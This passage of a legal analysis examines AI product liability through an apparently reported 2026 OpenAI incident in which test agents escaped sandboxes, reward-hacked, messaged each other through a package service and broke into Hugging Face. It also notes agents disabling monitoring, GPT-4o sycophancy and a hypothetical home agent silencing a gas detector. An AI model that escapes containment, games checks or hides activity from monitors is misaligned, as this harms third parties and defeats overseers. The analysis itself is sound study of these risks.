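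The resident would also have a stronger case on causation than the claimants in *Benavides*, because the home agent itself silenced the detector, whereas McGee was speeding and not looking at the road. A jury might assign the resident some fault for asking the agent to clear the warning, but a sleeping guest would have none. However, McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed Benavides Leon and Angulo even though they had no part in his use of Autopilot.

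A general-purpose agent is harder to restrict. A car can use a map to tell motorways from country lanes, but an agent that writes software may not be able to tell whether its code will end up in a game or a medical device. The developer's argument that nobody can remove the tendency is stronger in that case.

Closer monitoring could still help. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can record the agent's repeated cheating, as Tesla recorded McGee's lockouts, and a jury may ask why the developer did not act on those records.

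Relying on users to catch errors may not be enough, because people check less when a system usually works. Suppose one agent games 10% of tasks and its users catch nine in ten of those cases, so 1% of all tasks go wrong unnoticed. A better agent games only 3%, but its users trust it more and catch only half of those cases, so 1.5% of all tasks go wrong unnoticed despite its lower published failure rate.

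The timing rule could help an AI developer more than it helped Tesla. If a remedy appeared between the home agent's release and the poisoning, the company could ask a Florida jury to disregard it in a design claim. The resident would reply that each update is a new act of manufacture, or sue the company in negligence for not applying the remedy. Section 768.1257 does not define "manufacture", and its drafters in 1999 probably did not have in mind a product that its maker can change every week.

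## The Hugging Face intrusion: a fault in the model or in its containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the AI agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the test. Unlike *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a car that Tesla had sold and a driver who had misused it, the harm here involved neither a sale nor a careless customer.

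### How the agents got out

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and relied on sandboxes to keep the models off the internet. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had a limited internet connection.

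From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. By 13 July they had used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had exposed online, together with flaws in the company's own systems, to run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

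Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and that it linked it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions, which it calls reward hacking. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. After reading about the test online, they concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer, and kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the attack continued.

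Reward hacking usually harms the person who set the task, such as a programmer who receives a program that doesn't work. In this case it harmed Hugging Face, which had not bought the prototype, was not using it and had no warning that OpenAI was testing it. Emil Johnson, who caught polio after his daughter's vaccination, at least belonged to a community that the vaccine protected.

### The states' investigations and California's suit

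By 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that they wanted every record of the incident, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. They also demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe. Alabama, one of the 15 states, issued a subpoena on 24 August.

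The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. This contradicts OpenAI's account that the prototype was for internal use and its agents escaped during a test. The wording matters legally because product liability generally begins when a company supplies a product to someone.

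California opened its own formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law.

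Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, put growth ahead of safety and obstructed his investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious this is depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and how far the agents got. Eighty escapes in 80,000 runs would be one in a thousand, and 80 agents that reached other companies' computers would be much worse than 80 that stopped inside OpenAI's network. Even so, a company that has counted 80 such events should expect another.

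The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered the problem through its own alert and then contacted Hugging Face. The report's version is better for OpenAI, but it still means the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI began to shut the tests down.

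OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. There is good evidence that the tendency is widespread. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had also disclosed cases of models leaving their test environments.

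That evidence supports OpenAI's claim that nobody can yet remove the tendency to cheat. It is a weak defence of OpenAI's test environment, because labs have reason to expect cheating if all their models try it. A whole trade can fall short of reasonable care, as Judge Hand wrote in *The T. J. Hooper*.

### Why the product defences do not fit

Comment k and section 402A both apply to sellers. OpenAI had no customers to warn about the prototype, and no buyer had weighed its benefit against its risk. Hugging Face would therefore struggle to bring a claim under section 402A, and without such a claim OpenAI would not need comment k as a defence.

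GPT-5.6 Sol raises a slightly harder question, because a company may use the same model internally and in a product. But the copies that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards, instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI applies to the versions it supplies to customers, so OpenAI could argue that those copies were not the product.

The European rules fit this case no better. Hugging Face could not claim under the 2024 directive, which compensates only human beings, and the directive may not cover a developer's own tests. A court would therefore never consider whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

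This leaves internal use largely outside product liability, although the danger may be greatest there. Bonta alleges that the models OpenAI is now developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. A model can also do damage during ordinary work inside a company, not just in a hacking test. According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

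### What isolation and monitoring could have done

A negligence claim does not require a sale, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care to protect those its testing might foreseeably harm. OpenAI could not share the blame with someone like George McGee, because it set the tasks, ran the agents and controlled the network. It might point to the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's systems, which could reduce an award. Hugging Face would also have to show a kind of loss that negligence law compensates, since American courts often refuse damages for purely financial harm to a stranger.

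OpenAI's inability to cure reward hacking would only partly answer whether the fault lay in the model or in its containment. Containment limits what a model can reach, so it can work even if the model's tendencies don't change. OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to provide this, but they depended on a service connected to the internet. For the hacking tests, OpenAI could perhaps have copied the necessary software onto a disconnected server in advance. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own 2026 incidents.

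A second barrier helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Suppose each of two barriers fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, an agent gets past both in one run out of 10,000, so a test of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of at least one escape. If both barriers depend on the same service, one flaw can defeat both, and the same test may produce about ten escapes. OpenAI's agents also left messages about their discoveries in the package service, so one agent's success could help many others. OpenAI's technical report lists the need for independent security controls among its lessons.

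OpenAI also had several warnings before the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
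| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and staff found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known flaw and withdrew credentials, then resumed the tests on 7 July |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A court would probably find that little hindsight was needed, because staff had traced the June activity to the test while it was happening, and a company cannot normally excuse itself by saying that one team did not tell another. Keeping the tests off after 5 July until someone understood how the agents had taken over the service would very likely have prevented the break-in a few days later.

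Such precautions mostly require time, computing power and some loss of convenience. According to OpenAI, its earlier controls balanced security against usefulness, because some tasks needed software packages or web access. After the incident, it delayed its most advanced training runs, tightened isolation and committed much more computing power to monitoring the models' written reasoning. These measures are a burden for a company competing with other developers, but none of them depends on a scientific discovery.

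Courts in negligence cases often compare the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, disconnecting the hacking tests would cost $3 million and an intrusion would do $20 million of damage. If the chance of an intrusion is 5%, the expected harm is $1 million and the precaution looks excessive. Once agents have reached the internet and taken over an internal service, the chance might be 50%, which raises the expected harm to $10 million and makes the precaution clearly worth its cost. OpenAI's position was therefore much stronger in April than on 7 July.

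OpenAI had a reason to turn off the filters that stop a model from hacking, since a test cannot measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. That reason does not rule out a monitor that lets the model attack its assigned target but stops the run if it attacks anything else. OpenAI's technical report states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The October report of agents disabling monitoring suggests that such a monitor would have to run where the agents could not reach it.

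OpenAI could also have changed the tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Letting agents stop and ask for help might have reduced the pressure to cheat, as it did for GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*. Removing the unsolved tasks would have been worse, because they show whether a new model can do what earlier models could not.

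### The developer's side

OpenAI's best argument is that tests like ExploitGym are a precaution. A developer that doesn't know how well its model can hack cannot decide what safeguards to put on the released version. If courts made every failed test expensive, some companies might test less and discover a model's abilities only after customers or criminals had started using it. That would be bad even for companies like Hugging Face. The argument justifies running the test, but it is a much weaker reason for running it next to a service with an internet connection.

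OpenAI can also say that the behaviour went beyond what anyone expected. The agents found new flaws after the company had fixed an earlier one, divided up the work among themselves and attacked a company unrelated to their tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it an "attack unlike anything we've seen before", according to Axios. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. It found this with a monitor it had improved during the investigation, so the finding is weak evidence of what the company should have known in June.

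OpenAI was testing whether its models could find unknown flaws, so it had to allow for the possibility that they could. There were also signs from outside the company. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it did, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models cheating their way through a company's infrastructure had been "one of the topics I was focused on" there. Herbert-Voss also called the problem really difficult to defend against, which gives OpenAI some support, since a defendant can take reasonable care and still fail.

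KQED reports that California's law on advanced AI requires developers to tell the authorities about an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under that law to report the incident. The company might cite this as evidence that the state's legislators did not treat such tests as urgent, but a gap in a reporting rule doesn't give a company permission to be careless.

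### Why nuisance asks a different question

Negligence concerns how careful the defendant was. A public nuisance is, roughly, an activity or condition that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, and a court can order the defendant to end it. A nuisance claim depends on the defendant's conduct and on whether the public should have to put up with the result. Negligence and public nuisance both differ from the strict liability that some scholars propose for abnormally dangerous activities.

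OpenAI will probably argue that a break-in at one company does not affect a whole community. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues in reply that almost any product or service that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk next time, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is a reasonable account of the risk, but much of the harm it describes has not happened. OpenAI can also say that it has already fixed the conditions that led to the July intrusion, and the state would then rely on the other incidents to show a continuing danger.

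In a nuisance case, the claim that nobody knows how to fix the models can work against the developer. Four non-profit organisations used this claim in a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems", and gives this as a reason for a court to intervene. If a developer tells one judge that its models' behaviour cannot be fixed, another party may quote the statement to support an order to stop.

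Evidence about containment also affects the two kinds of case differently. If isolation is cheap and effective, OpenAI was probably negligent not to use it, but a court has little reason to ban the tests. If isolation cannot hold a model that finds new flaws faster than people can fix them, OpenAI has a better defence against the negligence claim, but the argument for stopping the tests is stronger. OpenAI would therefore like to say that containment was very difficult in July and is reliable now. That may be true, since the company learned a lot from the incident, but Bonta will ask why it could not have learned the same things from the warnings in May and June.

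The allegation of deception does not depend on technical limits, because a company that cannot control its models can still describe its controls accurately. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it tested dangerous models under strict supervision, the state of alignment research would not excuse it. The financial risk depends on how a court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant it proves responsible. If a court counted eighty incidents once each, a defendant's penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion.

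An order about future testing might affect OpenAI more than the penalties. Short of a ban, a judge could require OpenAI to run hacking tests on disconnected machines, with a monitor outside the agents' reach and a rule that staff must stop the test when an agent gets out. The models would still try to cheat, but they would have much less chance of reaching another company's computers.

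## GPT-4o and Claude Mythos: withdrawing a model or restricting its use

A developer can withdraw a model it cannot fix, restrict who may use it, or never release it, without waiting for a court order. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. A year later Anthropic kept an early Claude Mythos model off general sale. Neither company was responding to an agent that cheats on its tasks, but both decisions weaken the claim that a developer with an unsolved problem must sell its model anyway.

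### The update OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

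The cause was closely related to reward hacking. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that this reward, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A model that flatters users can get good ratings without giving the help that OpenAI wanted the ratings to measure.

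Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and personality and safety checks, asked experts to try the model by hand, and offered it to a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model, though some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

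A small trial is also likely to miss rare injuries. Suppose an update would push one user in 10,000 into a dangerous decision. A trial with 5,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of the people at risk. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 50,000 of them would be at risk. Withdrawing the update quickly would limit further exposure but would not undo the exposure that had already occurred.

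OpenAI would struggle to use a state-of-the-art defence for this update. It knew of the risk in general, and the version it restored was a safer alternative. Its published rules for model behaviour also discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A claimant could use that remark to argue that the update departed from its specifications and so had a manufacturing defect. Judge Bloom's reasoning in the Tesla case counts against this argument, because the flaw affected every copy.

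After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly. It would therefore find it hard to argue later that it had to release a model because nobody had a precise test for its faults.

A developer may worry that withdrawing a model amounts to admitting a defect. California bars the use of later safety measures as evidence of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict liability. A rollback could therefore be used as evidence against the developer. Leaving a dangerous version in use would usually be worse, since the developer would already know of the problem when any further injuries occurred.

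### What OpenAI pleaded in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the withdrawn version cannot have contributed to his death. His parents sued in August 2025 over the earlier version of GPT-4o, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and offered to help him write a note. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they plead design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence.

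OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Insurance Journal reports that the company said Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the IBTimes UK article *Adam Raine*, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the service. Its terms forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it to discuss suicide. The company also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. That defence looks doubtful because ChatGPT composes its own answers.

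Neither Insurance Journal nor IBTimes UK reports OpenAI raising a state-of-the-art defence. A company that denies causing the death has less need to argue that the flaw could not be fixed, but defendants often plead alternative defences, and OpenAI could still raise this one at trial.

According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges. The chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. OpenAI could use this in its defence by arguing that nobody knew how to keep the safeguards stable. The parents could reply that OpenAI didn't need to know, because it could have ended such conversations or passed them to a person. If ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times, OpenAI had that many chances to do so. The parents could compare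 this with the 23 times Tesla locked George McGee out of Autopilot.

OpenAI's defence based on its terms has the same weakness as Tesla's manual, because the company prohibited a use that its product still allowed. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". After the suit, the company added controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if the teenager may be in distress. Both are examples of restriction, because neither makes the model behave better.

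A newer model is a weaker candidate for the safer design. OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, so for every 100 such responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5 would still give almost 75 in the same situations. GPT-5 was also released in August 2025, four months after Adam's death.

### The other suits and where they stand

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* lists four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four of the seven concern the deaths of people aged 17 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those four allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and use the alleged breach to prove negligence. If a court accepted this argument, the limits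 of alignment research would matter less, because the law would set the standard of care. But the families would have to explain how OpenAI could have deliberately encouraged suicide when it did not choose the model's answers.

The claimants in the case over Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that OpenAI collected extensive information about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them. They also allege that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limits and encouraged him to use it in place of human support, and that OpenAI failed to warn of this (McGuireWoods, 2025). A developer can change a chatbot's warnings and how it presents itself without first solving sycophancy.

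The twelve coordinated cases in California, which include *Raine*, were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers filed four more private suits on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

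A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people were conspiring against him. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to pause or dismiss the case because of parallel proceedings in state court. He refused, and accused the company of "repeatedly" misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. Soelberg's mother was a bystander, so OpenAI cannot say that she accepted its terms or misused its chatbot.

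Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices and a public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and asks the court to stop these practices in Florida. One advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. The complaint says such advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes, though OpenAI can point to the notice about mistakes in ChatGPT itself.

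Florida's state-of-the-art statute covers design claims against manufacturers, so it would not help OpenAI against a claim of deception. Evidence that nobody can make a chatbot fully reliable could help the state, because it would make an unqualified promise of reliability harder to defend.

Eight more states brought similar suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers but filed separately, so courts in nine states may reach different conclusions about the same product. Iowa also makes a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If one court ordered stricter limits on ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to build a version for that state or apply the limits everywhere.

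### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

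Access widened within months, and by November 2026 the public could buy Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had therefore only delayed general access to this class of model while it prepared the software and the filters.

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic held back a valuable model while competing with OpenAI and Google, and said that its own safety policy did not require this. If a developer argued that competition makes restraint impossible, a claimant could cite the project as evidence that staged release is practicable. It is weaker evidence of what reasonable care requires, because a company may choose to be more careful than the law demands.

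The Mythos case applies only partly to reward hacking. Anthropic was worried about what people might do with the model, so it could reduce the risk by choosing trustworthy users. But an agent that games checks can harm an honest customer, and choosing customers carefully does not change how often it cheats. Skilled customers can still reduce the damage by judging whether to rely on the model's work, much as a doctor decides whether a drug suits a patient. A software company with its own security engineers can test that work first, which a household usually cannot do.

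The home-agent company could similarly release its agent first in all-electric houses, or in homes where an engineer has fitted a boiler cut-off. It could compare the agent's reports with the detectors' readings for several months and widen access if the results were good. This would also produce evidence on gas alarms, which the company's 3% average does not provide.

### When the law requires restraint

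American product liability law rarely requires a company to withdraw a product it has already sold. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order required the recall, or if the seller began a recall voluntarily and handled it carelessly. California goes further and lets a jury decide whether a reasonable maker would have recalled the product. That test could be demanding for a developer that runs its own models, because it can replace a faulty one quickly. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, without users having to return anything.

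Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants, addresses unsolved risks more directly. Providers must design these systems to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" and, where appropriate, add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable".

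Under this article, a provider only has to make design changes that are technically feasible, but if an unacceptable risk remains after it has done everything feasible, it has not complied and is not entitled to sell the system. A developer might reply that an incurable propensity is outside the article's scope, which is limited to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. But that wording includes risks that can only be mitigated, and the home-agent company can mitigate the danger by blocking commands to gas detectors.

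The larger difficulty is deciding what "acceptable" means. Article 9 gives no figure, and the provider makes the initial judgment. The home agent might not count as high-risk unless the company sold it as a safety component of a boiler or another product covered by the Act. In May 2026, European negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, a breach could also help a claimant obtain a presumption of defect under the 2024 product liability directive.

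The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to developers of the most capable models who choose to sign it. Its safety chapter requires them to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk in advance. They may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks meet those criteria. If the risks don't meet them, the developer must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

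The United States has no comparable rule for a developer's internal use of a model. The EU code covers systemic risks such as loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, so it would not stop the sale of a home agent that occasionally poisons a family. Signatories also write their own criteria, so a company could set a lenient threshold and meet it, although the Commission's AI Office can question whether the threshold is adequate.

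The two leading American state laws do not directly forbid the release of a dangerous model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer decides whether to release the model, but it must follow its own framework. A company that promises to withhold a model above a certain risk level can therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. Because the law holds developers to what they promise, it gives them a reason to write vague frameworks.

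The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much like California's law. The change would not defeat an ordinary negligence claim, even if a developer argued that New York had considered and rejected a duty to withhold, because a decision not to create one penalty does not authorise careless releases.

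Some campaigners want a court to impose the missing duty. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs say the five AI companies they are suing "must be stopped", and rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. According to their complaint, Anthropic stated in a November 2026 share-registration document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If research has not found a solution and insurers cannot cover the loss, prevention is the only one of Advocate General Tesauro's three protections left, which may mean restricting a model or not building it. This argument is stronger for catastrophes than for the home agent, because an insurer could price the injuries the agent causes.

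### What holding back would cost

Withholding a useful model can harm people, as Justice Mosk argued about withholding drugs. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to wait for Mythos Preview, which could have found flaws in their systems. For GPT-4o, the evidence of lost benefit is harder to interpret. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. The company soon restored it for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests show that people valued the model, but the families in the California cases say that users' attachment to it was part of the danger.

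Refusing to sell a product gives up all of its benefits, while restricting it may give up very little. OpenAI lost only the improvements in a single update when it restored the earlier GPT-4o. The objection about lost benefits is therefore strongest when the danger comes from the product's main function, as with the hospital system that detects infections.

Developers also say that if they hold back, less careful rivals will take their customers. In the earlier example, the home agent exposes 300 of a million households to gas each year. Suppose the company withdraws it, half the households switch to a rival agent that is twice as dangerous, and the rest buy nothing. The rival then exposes 300 households, as many as before. If three-quarters of the households switch, the number rises to 450. If the company had instead blocked the agent's access to alarms, it could have kept its customers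 and prevented most of the original 300 exposures.

So the argument about rivals can be a good reason to keep a model available, but it is a poor reason to leave its use unrestricted. It is also a weak defence in court, because a company is liable for the injuries its own product causes. The rival faces the same liability, and if a judge excused each company because of the other, victims would have no claim against either.

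A model that a developer withholds from the public can still be dangerous inside the company, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A long delay before release may increase this risk if staff use the time to give the model harder tasks and wider access. A developer that decides a model is too unreliable to sell therefore also needs to restrict its own use of it.

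## Bills and scholarly proposals on who should bear the remaining risk

Nobody can yet remove all of a model's bad tendencies, so even a developer that tests its model carefully and restricts what it can do will sometimes injure someone. The injured person bears that loss if the law accepts the state-of-the-art defence, but if the law abolishes the defence, the developer pays and can pass the cost on to its customers. American legislators and scholars have proposed rules at both extremes and several in between.

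### Blaming the model

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In a California court, the home-agent company could not argue that the agent silenced the detector of its own accord. The resident could not argue this either if a poisoned guest sued them for giving the order.

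The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this excuse. It cites an attempt by Air Canada, which called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong advice about a discount. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

AB 316 leaves the state-of-the-art defence almost untouched. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text preserves that evidence, along with "any other affirmative defense", and the claimant must still prove every element of the claim. The home-agent company can still argue that nobody knew how to train a safer agent, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. In practice, the second argument is close to blaming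 the agent.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tried to close that gap in the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill it published for state legislatures in July 2026. Section 4(c) rules out any defence that an AI model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Section 4(b) treats a harmful output as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw it. The home-agent company could no longer defend itself by saying that it knew the agent gamed checks but never expected it to game a gas alarm. Foreseeability would still matter, because the bill keeps each state's existing tests for a defect, many of which require the claimant to show a foreseeable risk.

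### Proving a safer design

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The federal bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer.

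In design cases, however, the bill largely accepts a state-of-the-art defence based on inability to remove a risk. Under the text before the U.S. Senate, the claimant must prove that the foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided" by a reasonable alternative design at the time of sale or distribution. This is nearly the wording of the 1998 restatement. If no such design existed, the claim fails, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill does not define that phrase. The firm also traces the bill partly to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts laws for conservative state legislators.

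Claimants may be able to avoid the requirement to name a safer alternative design. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, they could sue on any of four grounds: negligent design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The summary applies the requirement only to negligent design. If judges read the bill that way, a claimant could plead strict liability without naming a safer design. Developers would presumably reply that this makes the requirement pointless.

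Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also cover financial loss and emotional distress. Someone whose agent falsely reported paying an invoice could therefore claim compensation, which the European directive does not allow. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

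Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined the bill as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would also create claims for defective design and inadequate warnings.

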